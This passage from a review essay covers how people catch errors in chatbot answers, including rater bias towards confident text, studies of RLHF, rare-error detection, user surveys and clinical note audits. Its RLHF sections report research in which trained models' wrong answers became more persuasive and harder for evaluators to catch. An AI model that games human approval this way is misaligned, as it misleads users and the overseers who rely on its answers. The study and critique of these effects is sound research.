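| Truth-default theory | Nothing has prompted the reader to ask whether the reply is true | A warning about the reply from someone else |
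| Fluency and repetition | The reply is easy to read and feels familiar | Awkward wording or text that is hard to read |
| Knowledge neglect | Moses fits the story almost as well as Noah | A name that fits less well, such as Nixon |
| Cost and benefit | Checking is not worth the effort | A reward for accuracy, or the passage from Genesis beside the reply |
| Cognitive surrender | The reader has left the thinking to the AI | The same reply from a person |

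Song and Schwarz (2008), in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, found that more people noticed the wrong name in the Moses question when it was printed in a hard-to-read font, which suggests that ease of reading contributes to knowledge neglect. But Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, pooled 17 experiments with the Cognitive Reflection Test, the puzzles that Shaw and Nave later used, and found that hard-to-read fonts did not make people more accurate.

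### Confident wording

A chatbot's answer can sound confident as well as fluent. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models, including Meta's Llama 2, write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative or uncertain, or to use complex or simple language. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, then marked the errors, and the three researchers checked a sample themselves.

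| Instruction to the model | Marked factually wrong by crowd workers | Marked factually wrong by the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The authoritative texts contained errors about twice as often as the uncertain ones, but crowd workers marked errors in them less than a third as often. The last column is not a detection rate, since some of the crowd workers' marks may have been false alarms. The crowd workers' figures also combine several people's verdicts on each text. The researchers' figures come from only about 60 texts per instruction, and the researchers knew what they expected to find. Even so, these problems can't easily explain such a large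 difference between the authoritative and uncertain texts.

The crowd workers also worked quickly. They earned 60 pence for checking a pair of texts for seven kinds of error, and the typical worker earned over £13 an hour, which suggests that each pair took less than three minutes. At that pace, few could have looked up many facts. But they hurried through texts in every style, so haste alone can't explain why they missed more errors in the authoritative ones.

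Crowd workers missed similar shares of the errors in the simple and complex texts. If ease of reading hides errors, they should have missed more in the simple texts. This is only a rough test of the fluency account, because people also rated the simple texts as less assertive, which may have offset any effect of ease.

In an earlier experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowd workers judged texts, some of which answered a different prompt from the one on the screen. The workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Their general impression of each text seems to have influenced their judgment of particular errors. A good impression may similarly make people overlook real errors.

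### How training on human approval could make errors more persuasive

Raters' habits affect language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores. If raters approve of wrong answers that sound right, the language model can score higher by producing more of them.

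Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowd workers score the overall quality of the texts, and these scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68). Factual errors lowered the scores much less than refusals to answer did. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, also sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got similar quality scores. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models differed in other ways too.

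Raters may even reward falsehoods that they recognize. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed crowd workers pairs of ChatGPT replies about recent events and told them that one reply was false and the other admitted to not knowing. The workers preferred the false reply in 69.6% of 355 choices, but this figure is uncertain because the paper's breakdown by gender assigns the same 247 choices to the honest reply. In another experiment, workers also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen reply was true, and they preferred the false reply in 68% of 400 choices. Participants commented that admitting ignorance made them trust ChatGPT more, even though most of them chose the false reply.

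#### Wen and colleagues' experiment

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's errors harder to catch. The experiments used small models on two tasks. In the reading task, a version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote a program to solve a hard algorithmic problem.

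The researchers trained the reading model in two ways. One used a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments of this type. The other used a reward model trained on the judgments of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two models. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. In a pilot, programmers had judged programs mainly by writing a few simple tests. Passing the two easiest tests correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63). Correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

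People then judged answers from before and after this training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could see the full passage. For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers had started with 45 people for reading and 20 for programming, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, including some who blindly agreed with the model. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments. Each task used 250 questions, and no evaluator saw the same question twice.

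| Task and reward | Acceptance of wrong answers, before → after | Wrong judgments, before → after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The first column of results covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions can't explain the increase. After training, the evaluators detected only 30% to 35% of the wrong answers in the reading task and 52% of the wrong programs.

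The last two columns also make it possible to estimate which answers gained approval. Wrong judgments consist of wrong answers that evaluators accept and correct answers that they reject. If the share of correct answers stayed exactly the same, then

rise in accepted wrong answers = ½(rise in approval + rise in wrong judgments)

rise in accepted correct answers = ½(rise in approval − rise in wrong judgments)

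For programming, accepted wrong answers rose by about 14 percentage points as a share of all answers, while accepted correct answers did not change. For reading, accepted wrong answers rose by about 8 points and accepted correct answers by about 1 with the Chatbot Arena reward. With the other reward, accepted wrong answers rose by about 11 points and accepted correct answers fell by about 5. Almost all the additional approval therefore went to wrong answers. The evaluators had become worse at telling wrong answers from correct ones. If the answers had only become easier to read, the evaluators should have accepted more of both.

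Evaluators used the full three minutes per reading answer with both the untrained and the trained model. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes with the trained model than with the untrained one. The examples the researchers read suggest that the trained model's wrong arguments were more coherent and seemed better supported, while its wrong programs were harder to follow and more likely to pass simple tests.

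Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself and tested them on 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. On the reading task, these models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the training rewards.

#### Objections to the experiment

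Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran part of the reading experiment and found serious problems in the training. The software cut the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's assessment, this removed information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward models never saw the passages. Under these conditions, a model has little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound correct. In the rerun, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

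Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, so the full text made a large difference. In the programming task, the software had cut about a third of the problem descriptions. It had also limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training.

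Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in a version posted on the discussion site LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often shortens long texts, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters without time to read them. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

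The critique weakens the case that ordinary RLHF makes errors more persuasive, but it does not overturn the finding that evaluators with the full passages accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model, whatever made those answers convincing. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the errors that remained at 72% accuracy were also harder to catch. Their rerun used a 2024 model, so the question remains open for models from 2025 and 2026. Developers now also train models directly on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, which is closer to the correctness reward that caused much less of the problem.

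### How well the accounts fit the experiments

The cost-benefit account best explains why explanations helped with the law school questions, where students could check them easily, but not with the visual puzzles, where checking took more effort. The law school explanations were presumably fluent too, so fluency alone can't explain why people who read them caught more errors. The account also fits the findings that people given links rarely opened them, and that people rejected more wrong advice when they received payment and feedback.

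The idea that people skip checking because it takes too much effort explains less well why they miss errors that are easy to check. People often accepted answers that contradicted the accompanying explanation, even though checking would have taken seconds. They may have felt that even a few seconds were not worth the effort, but treating every missed error as proof of this only restates the finding. Vasconcelos and colleagues avoided this circularity by varying the difficulty of the mazes and explanations, and by separately estimating how much people valued different explanations. Most experiments with language models have no such independent measure of effort.

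Partial matching is a better explanation for these easy errors. A reader who sees a relevant analysis followed by a plausible conclusion may accept that the two roughly fit without comparing them in detail. Partial matching also fits the finding that people catch large errors more often than small ones, but so does ignorance of the facts. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to find out what people know, as Erickson and Mattson did. It is best to ask after the task, because asking beforehand reminds people of knowledge they might otherwise neglect.

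Experiments in which people answer before they see the advice give weak evidence of this. In the alien medicine task without a timer, people who answered first overrelied less than those who saw the advice first. The gap was small in the second experiment, though, and may exist only because people stuck to their first answers. Knowledge neglect can't explain every error that experts accept. The doctors who gave up a right answer for a wrong one when using CORA had already used their knowledge to reach the right answer, so something about the advice must have changed their minds.

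Fluency could explain why explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong, in the experiments on facts extracted from articles and on factual questions. But the explanations also gave reasons, which people may sensibly treat as evidence, and none of these experiments varied ease of reading while keeping the content the same. Hosking and colleagues came closer to doing so, and found a large effect of confident wording but little sign of an effect of simple wording. People may have missed errors in the confident texts because they took confidence as a sign of knowledge, rather than because the texts were easy to read. The evidence on repetition is even weaker, because the Alzheimer's study could not separate the effect of repetition from that of search.

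Truth-default theory fits people's general lean towards acceptance and the finding that contradictions made some of them suspicious. It explains less about rating tasks, which ask people to judge the accuracy of every answer. That request should be enough to make them consider whether an answer is true, yet participants still accepted many false ones. Levine allows that people can lean towards belief even while considering whether something is true, but that lean then needs its own explanation. Saying that people accept answers by default adds little unless the theory also specifies what would make them stop. The evidence on whether warnings do so is mixed. One warning helped people judge false answers to common questions, but the standard ChatGPT warning had no clear effect on medical students.

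Cognitive surrender has the weakest support as a separate explanation. Shaw and Nave report that a time limit increased surrender relative to offloading (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044), but this comparison leaves out people who rejected the advice and still answered wrongly. With them included, the time limit raised the share of trials in which people followed wrong advice by only about 4 percentage points.

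Shaw and Nave also present their third experiment as a way to distinguish surrender from a simple habit of trusting AI. They reason that if people defer because the AI seems accurate, feedback on its errors should make them defer less. People did follow wrong advice less often when they received payment and feedback. Shaw and Nave emphasize that surrender persisted, but the drop fits a habit of trust at least as well. Their personality results support the idea of surrender somewhat more. In the pooled data, people who enjoy effortful thinking were less likely to follow wrong advice, although neither of the first two experiments found a reliable link by itself.

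If surrender is specific to AI, people should also defer more to a chatbot than to another source that gives the same answer. There is little sign of this in the reading experiments. People found false health claims more believable in a forum post than in a ChatGPT conversation, and removing the names ChatGPT and Wikipedia did not change how credible people found the texts. But neither result comes from a live conversation, and Shaw and Nave's experiments had no human adviser for comparison. A direct test would give people the same wrong answers in the same chat window, tell half of them that a person was replying, and record how much of the problem they worked through before they answered.

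## How far the experimental rates apply to ordinary use

In most of the experiments described so far, between a fifth and two-thirds of the answers were wrong. The researchers supplied the questions, and participants who missed an error lost a small bonus at most. Everyday users encounter fewer errors, are not usually asked to look for them, and have their own reasons for wanting a correct answer.

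Some of these differences raise detection and others lower it. Asking participants to judge accuracy probably raises it. The stakes in ordinary use may raise it when a report is going to a client and lower it when someone asks a question out of curiosity. People who have a chatbot edit their own work know the subject better than most participants did, but people often consult a chatbot because they don't know the answer.

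Models have also improved. GPT-3.5 made errors in 52% of its answers to Stack Overflow questions in 2023. In Lijo's *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, a small Anthropic model, wrote 140 short briefs with figures from company filings, and an automatic check found no errors. The tasks are too different to show a trend, and finding no errors in 140 briefs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. People also give better models harder work, so the error rate in actual use may fall more slowly than on a fixed task.

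The error share also depends on whether it is counted per statement or per document. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, an AI system wrongly recorded 46 of 2,160 details (2%) of simulated medication histories. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a record with ten details would have about an 18% chance of containing at least one error, and a record with 35 details about a 50% chance.

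### Rare targets in visual search

Most psychological research on rare targets has used images. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of trials. People missed 7% of the common targets and 30% of the rare ones, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect matters in jobs such as breast cancer screening, where there are three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of the effect among trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers.

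Searchers may give up sooner when targets are rare, or demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. Their 60 participants looked for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that higher monetary rewards for rare targets made people better at finding them, but that prevalence had a stronger effect.

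Part of the effect is a shift in response bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled medical images and received feedback on some of them. When the share of targets among the feedback images rose from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues instead found a gain in sensitivity. The students in their study looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays, and found it more often when the researchers added extra displays containing a T, with feedback on those displays. False alarms did not increase, but they were so rare (under 2.2%) that a small change would have been hard to see.

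No published experiment appears to have tested the low-prevalence effect on people reading a language model's text. A test would give two groups the same wrong answers, mixed with many correct answers for one group and few for the other. The closest evidence comes from the video experiment, in which people relied more on the assistant after two rounds of good answers. This is consistent with the effect, but people may also have relied on the assistant more because they were getting used to it.

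Rarity can only reduce the detection of errors that the reader is able to catch, so the effect probably carries over to some errors and not others. A person who compares a summary with its source line by line, and has found nothing wrong in the last 50 summaries, is in much the same position as a baggage screener. But the screener knows what a gun looks like, while a reader who has never heard the true date of a battle will miss a wrong date however common errors are.

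### What the same reader achieves when errors are rare

Suppose a reader detects 40% of wrong answers and mistakenly flags 10% of correct ones, rates close to those of the teachers in Dong and colleagues' experiment. If the reader sees 1,000 answers and 300 are wrong, the reader catches 120 errors and misses 180. The reader also flags 70 of the 700 correct answers, so 120 of the 190 flags, or 63%, are right.

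If only 20 of the 1,000 answers are wrong, the reader catches 8 errors and misses 12, but flags 98 correct answers. Fewer than 8% of the flags are now right. In general, with error share *e*, detection rate *D* and false-alarm rate *F*:

share of flags that are right = *eD* / [*eD* + (1 − *e*)*F*]

However, detection could fall below 40%, as in the third and fourth rows of the table. In the third, the reader is as sensitive as before (d' is about 1.0) but more reluctant to flag anything. In the fourth, the reader pays less attention and detects half as many errors, with no change in false alarms. Nobody has measured the rates in these two rows, so they are illustrations.

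| 1,000 answers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% wrong | 40% | 10% | 120 | 180 | 70 | 63% |
| 2% wrong, same rates | 40% | 10% | 8 | 12 | 98 | 8% |
| 2% wrong, more reluctant to flag | 15% | 2% | 3 | 17 | 20 | 13% |
| 2% wrong, less attentive | 20% | 10% | 4 | 16 | 98 | 4% |

When 2% of the answers are wrong, even a reader who misses all 20 errors accepts far fewer than the 180 missed when 30% are wrong. A more accurate model therefore reduces the number of errors that people accept, even if it makes them much worse at catching the errors that remain. But if the rates stay the same when 2% of the answers are wrong, more than nine in ten of the reader's suspicions are unfounded, which gives the reader a reason to stop following them up.

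Checking less can be sensible. Lijo sets out a simple model of a worker who looks for a defect in a draft, where the chance of finding it rises with time but each extra minute adds less. Let *m* be the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is there, *r* the minutes needed to repair it, and *c* the minutes it costs later if it gets through. The worker who wants to lose the least time overall should keep checking until the chance that the draft still contains an undetected defect has fallen to

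*m* / (*c* − *r*)

With Lijo's figures of 5, 10 and 600 minutes, this is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Such a worker lets through 8 or 9 defects per 1,000 drafts whether 30% or 2% of the drafts are defective. The detection rate is about 97% in the first case and 58% in the second. It drops to zero once fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, because checking would take more time than it saves.

A low detection rate for rare errors therefore does not necessarily mean that people are careless. In this model, the danger comes from misjudging the error share. A worker who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are checks too little and lets up to ten times as many through. Lijo tested some of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people.

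### How people respond to the error share they see

The model assumes that people know how often the tool is wrong and act on that knowledge. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how strongly people respond to this information. The 577 participants, all US adults, saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then saw a summary that included the error rate.

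Next, participants bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them 50 cents. The computer drew a random price, and anyone whose bid was at least that high paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid as a share of the reward |
|---|---|---|
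| 1 | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | 42% |

Both drops were statistically significant but small. The tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, while bids fell by less than a quarter. Participants had to write their own prompts, so they may have expected to do worse than the demonstration. But if that lowered everyone's chances by the same proportion, the bid of 27 cents should have fallen to 15 cents, but it fell only to 21. The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to discourage people more than failures on hard ones, but the difference (23 cents compared with 25) was not significant.

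Participants were told how often the tool had failed, so the experiment measured willingness to pay rather than error detection. Its lowest error rate, 10%, is also too high to show what happens when errors are very rare. But if people who are told the error rate adjust this little, users who know only about the errors they notice will probably adjust even less.

### Planted errors and natural errors

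Many of the detection rates in the experiments come from planted errors. These rates would overstate detection in ordinary use if planted errors were easier to catch than the errors models make on their own. Lijo warns that they can be, and cites Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. However, the reviewers in that paper were five language models that looked for bugs in computer code, and the paper contains no data on how well people detect errors.

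The comparison between planted and real bugs is hard to interpret, even as evidence about models. Kumar and colleagues scored each model with F1, which combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that were right. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. The planted bugs were in code changes with a median length of 5 lines, compared with 117 lines for the real ones. The researchers also identified the real bugs automatically, counting any code that a later fix removed or changed as a bug. Some of those changes were only formatting or tidying, so a model could lose points for failing to report a bug that did not exist.

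The same model scored 0.364 on a separate set of 50 real code changes for which people had listed the problems. The projects were different, but this suggests that much of the drop to 0.066 came from the labels and the length of the changes. The real bugs also came from established software projects, not from a language model's answers.

For people reading a model's text, how well the experimental rates apply to ordinary use probably depends on how researchers plant the errors. A false detail edited into a finished text can clash with the sentences around it, like the advice to scare off a wolf by avoiding its attention, which makes it easier to catch than an error in an answer the model has made consistent with it. But researchers can also make errors harder to catch by choosing the most tempting mistake, as Shaw and Nave did, or by having a model write the most convincing case for it. Natural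 errors range from miscounting the letters in a word to subtle mistakes on questions that the reader would also get wrong.

The existing rates don't show whether people detect planted errors as often as a model's own. People rejected 35% of GPT-3.5's own wrong verdicts in the fact-checking experiment, and programmers identified 61% of its wrong answers. Detection rates for planted errors range from about a quarter to more than half. The tasks and readers differ so much that the overlap means little. A proper comparison would give the same people both kinds of error in the same task, matched for size and subject.

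Comparing planted with natural errors becomes harder as models improve, because natural errors become rarer. Lijo planned such a comparison, but the model's 140 briefs contained no natural errors. Song and colleagues found only one invented statement in 50 emergency discharge drafts. To estimate a detection rate of around 40% to within 10 percentage points, researchers need about 92 judgments of wrong answers. That takes about 310 judgments in all if 30% of the answers are wrong, and about 4,600 if 2% are. Researchers studying rare errors therefore have a strong practical reason to plant them.

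### What users say about checking

Surveys show what people think they do in ordinary use, when no researcher is watching. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). They work at Google and at the research institute of the Ad Council, an advertising nonprofit. Seventy percent of respondents said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they checked results at least sometimes, and 13% said they always did.

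Their reasons fit the account in which people check when the benefit seems worth the effort. They checked work they were responsible for, such as material for a client, and skipped checks when the question was unimportant or when checking would use up the time they were trying to save. Some had checked at first but stopped once the answers kept turning out well. One would expect this if people check less as errors become rarer, but a single survey cannot show whether they also missed more errors.

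About a quarter of the 890 mentioned comparing results with other sources. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues point out that this approach leaves unchecked any error that raises no suspicion. For people who check only suspicious answers, the detection rate cannot exceed the share of wrong answers that look suspicious, however thorough the check.

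Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, found similar habits in a survey of 187 users, almost all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. Of these, 38% said they always verified answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. Some who said they always verified also admitted to relying on the model's summaries without question. They also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy. The surveys differ in wording and samples, but the gap between their results is a reason not to treat any one figure as the true rate of checking.

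In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 68% of users said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. Most of those who had encountered one recognized it by the poor quality of the content. Two participants lost trust only after seeing an example in the survey. One of them had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts and now wondered whether those summaries contained errors.

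Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 computer engineering students how they identify hallucinations. Two said they couldn't. The others' answers contained 96 usable comments, and just over half described judging the answer by its appearance. Students became suspicious when an answer was illogical, too general, too long or without sources. The remaining 46% of comments described verifying the answer, about 70% of them through outside checks, such as consulting course slides or running the code, and 30% by asking the same model again.

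Asking again won't expose a false answer that the model repeats every time, and some students noticed that the model would change a right answer to agree with them. Judging an answer by its appearance is also unreliable, since the errors in most of the experiments were fluent and plausible. Nearly a quarter of the students' complaints about hallucinations concerned wrong or nonexistent sources. This may mean that models often invent sources, or just that nonexistent sources are easy to discover.

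### Audits of documents in use

Workplace records avoid some of the problems of memory and self-report. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. An AI system listened to patients' visits and drafted 7,545 notes for 31 physicians. The physicians assessed 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit.

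| Problem reported in the draft | Share of 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the physician would have included | 18.0% |
| Contained invented information | 11.5% |
| Misused or misattributed something said during the visit | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| Any error with a risk of serious harm if left uncorrected | 5.3% |

The serious errors included a false statement that a patient had diabetes and an instruction to start taking aspirin that the physician never gave. These figures cover only the drafts, so they don't give a detection rate or the number of errors that remained in the notes that went into patients' records.

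The software company also supplied editing data for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed. Physicians may have left some notes untouched because they needed no changes, since 68% of the assessed drafts raised no concerns. To find out whether physicians were missing errors, the researchers would have had to compare the edits with known errors in the same notes.

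Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, came closer to ordinary use by examining text after people had edited it. They took 100 hospital stays in New York from December 2023, each with one summary by the patient's own physicians and another by a system built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten junior doctors had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions. Neither group knew which summaries the system had written.

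In 26% of the 200 comparisons, the senior physicians judged that the version that began as a human summary contained fewer false statements. They favoured the model's version in 9.5% and saw no difference in the rest. The junior doctors had changed almost a third of the model's text on average, but false statements evidently remained. Most of the differences were slight, and the senior physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward wording or events in the wrong order. They also rated the model's versions as more complete.

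The comparison can't be turned into a detection rate, since nobody counted the false statements before and after editing. The editors had not treated the patients and had only three minutes, so physicians who edit summaries of their own patients may catch more. The models could not take in a whole record at once, so the system had to summarize its own summaries, which Small and colleagues say often caused errors in chronology. Newer models can read much longer texts, so such errors should now be less common.

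### Errors that nobody noticed

Users can report only the errors they notice, so the number of reports depends on both the error share and the detection rate, and neither can be worked out from the reports alone. Someone who remembers 8 errors in 1,000 answers may have seen 20 and caught 40% of them, or seen 80 and caught 10%. A survey of careful users of a poor model could find the same number of reported errors as a survey of careless users of a good one.

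The same problem affects audits by the people who use the text. The physicians in Taylor and colleagues' study reported invented information in 11.5% of the drafts. Assuming they raised no false alarms, the true share was about 14% if they noticed it in 80% of the drafts that contained it, and about 29% if they noticed it in only 40%. They had been present at the visit and had a form with a question about each type of error, so they probably noticed more than they would have during routine work. But a physician who misremembered the visit in a way that matched an error would have missed it in both the edit and the audit.

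Lijo recommends that independent auditors check finished work without knowing whether a model helped to produce it. Auditors miss errors too, but they are less likely to miss the same ones as the user. Auditing work done without a model also shows how many errors people would have made anyway. The audit needs a large sample if errors are rare.

Many countries require airports to use software that occasionally inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. This measures the detection rate under ordinary working conditions, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that it may also make screeners better at finding real weapons. An organization could similarly plant errors in a small share of a model's drafts and remove any that reviewers missed before the documents went out. How closely the planted errors resembled natural ones would matter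 a great deal. Becker and colleagues found that the extra targets helped people find rare targets of the same kind but helped little with other kinds, so reviewers who practised on misspelled medicine names might be no better at noticing a missing warning.
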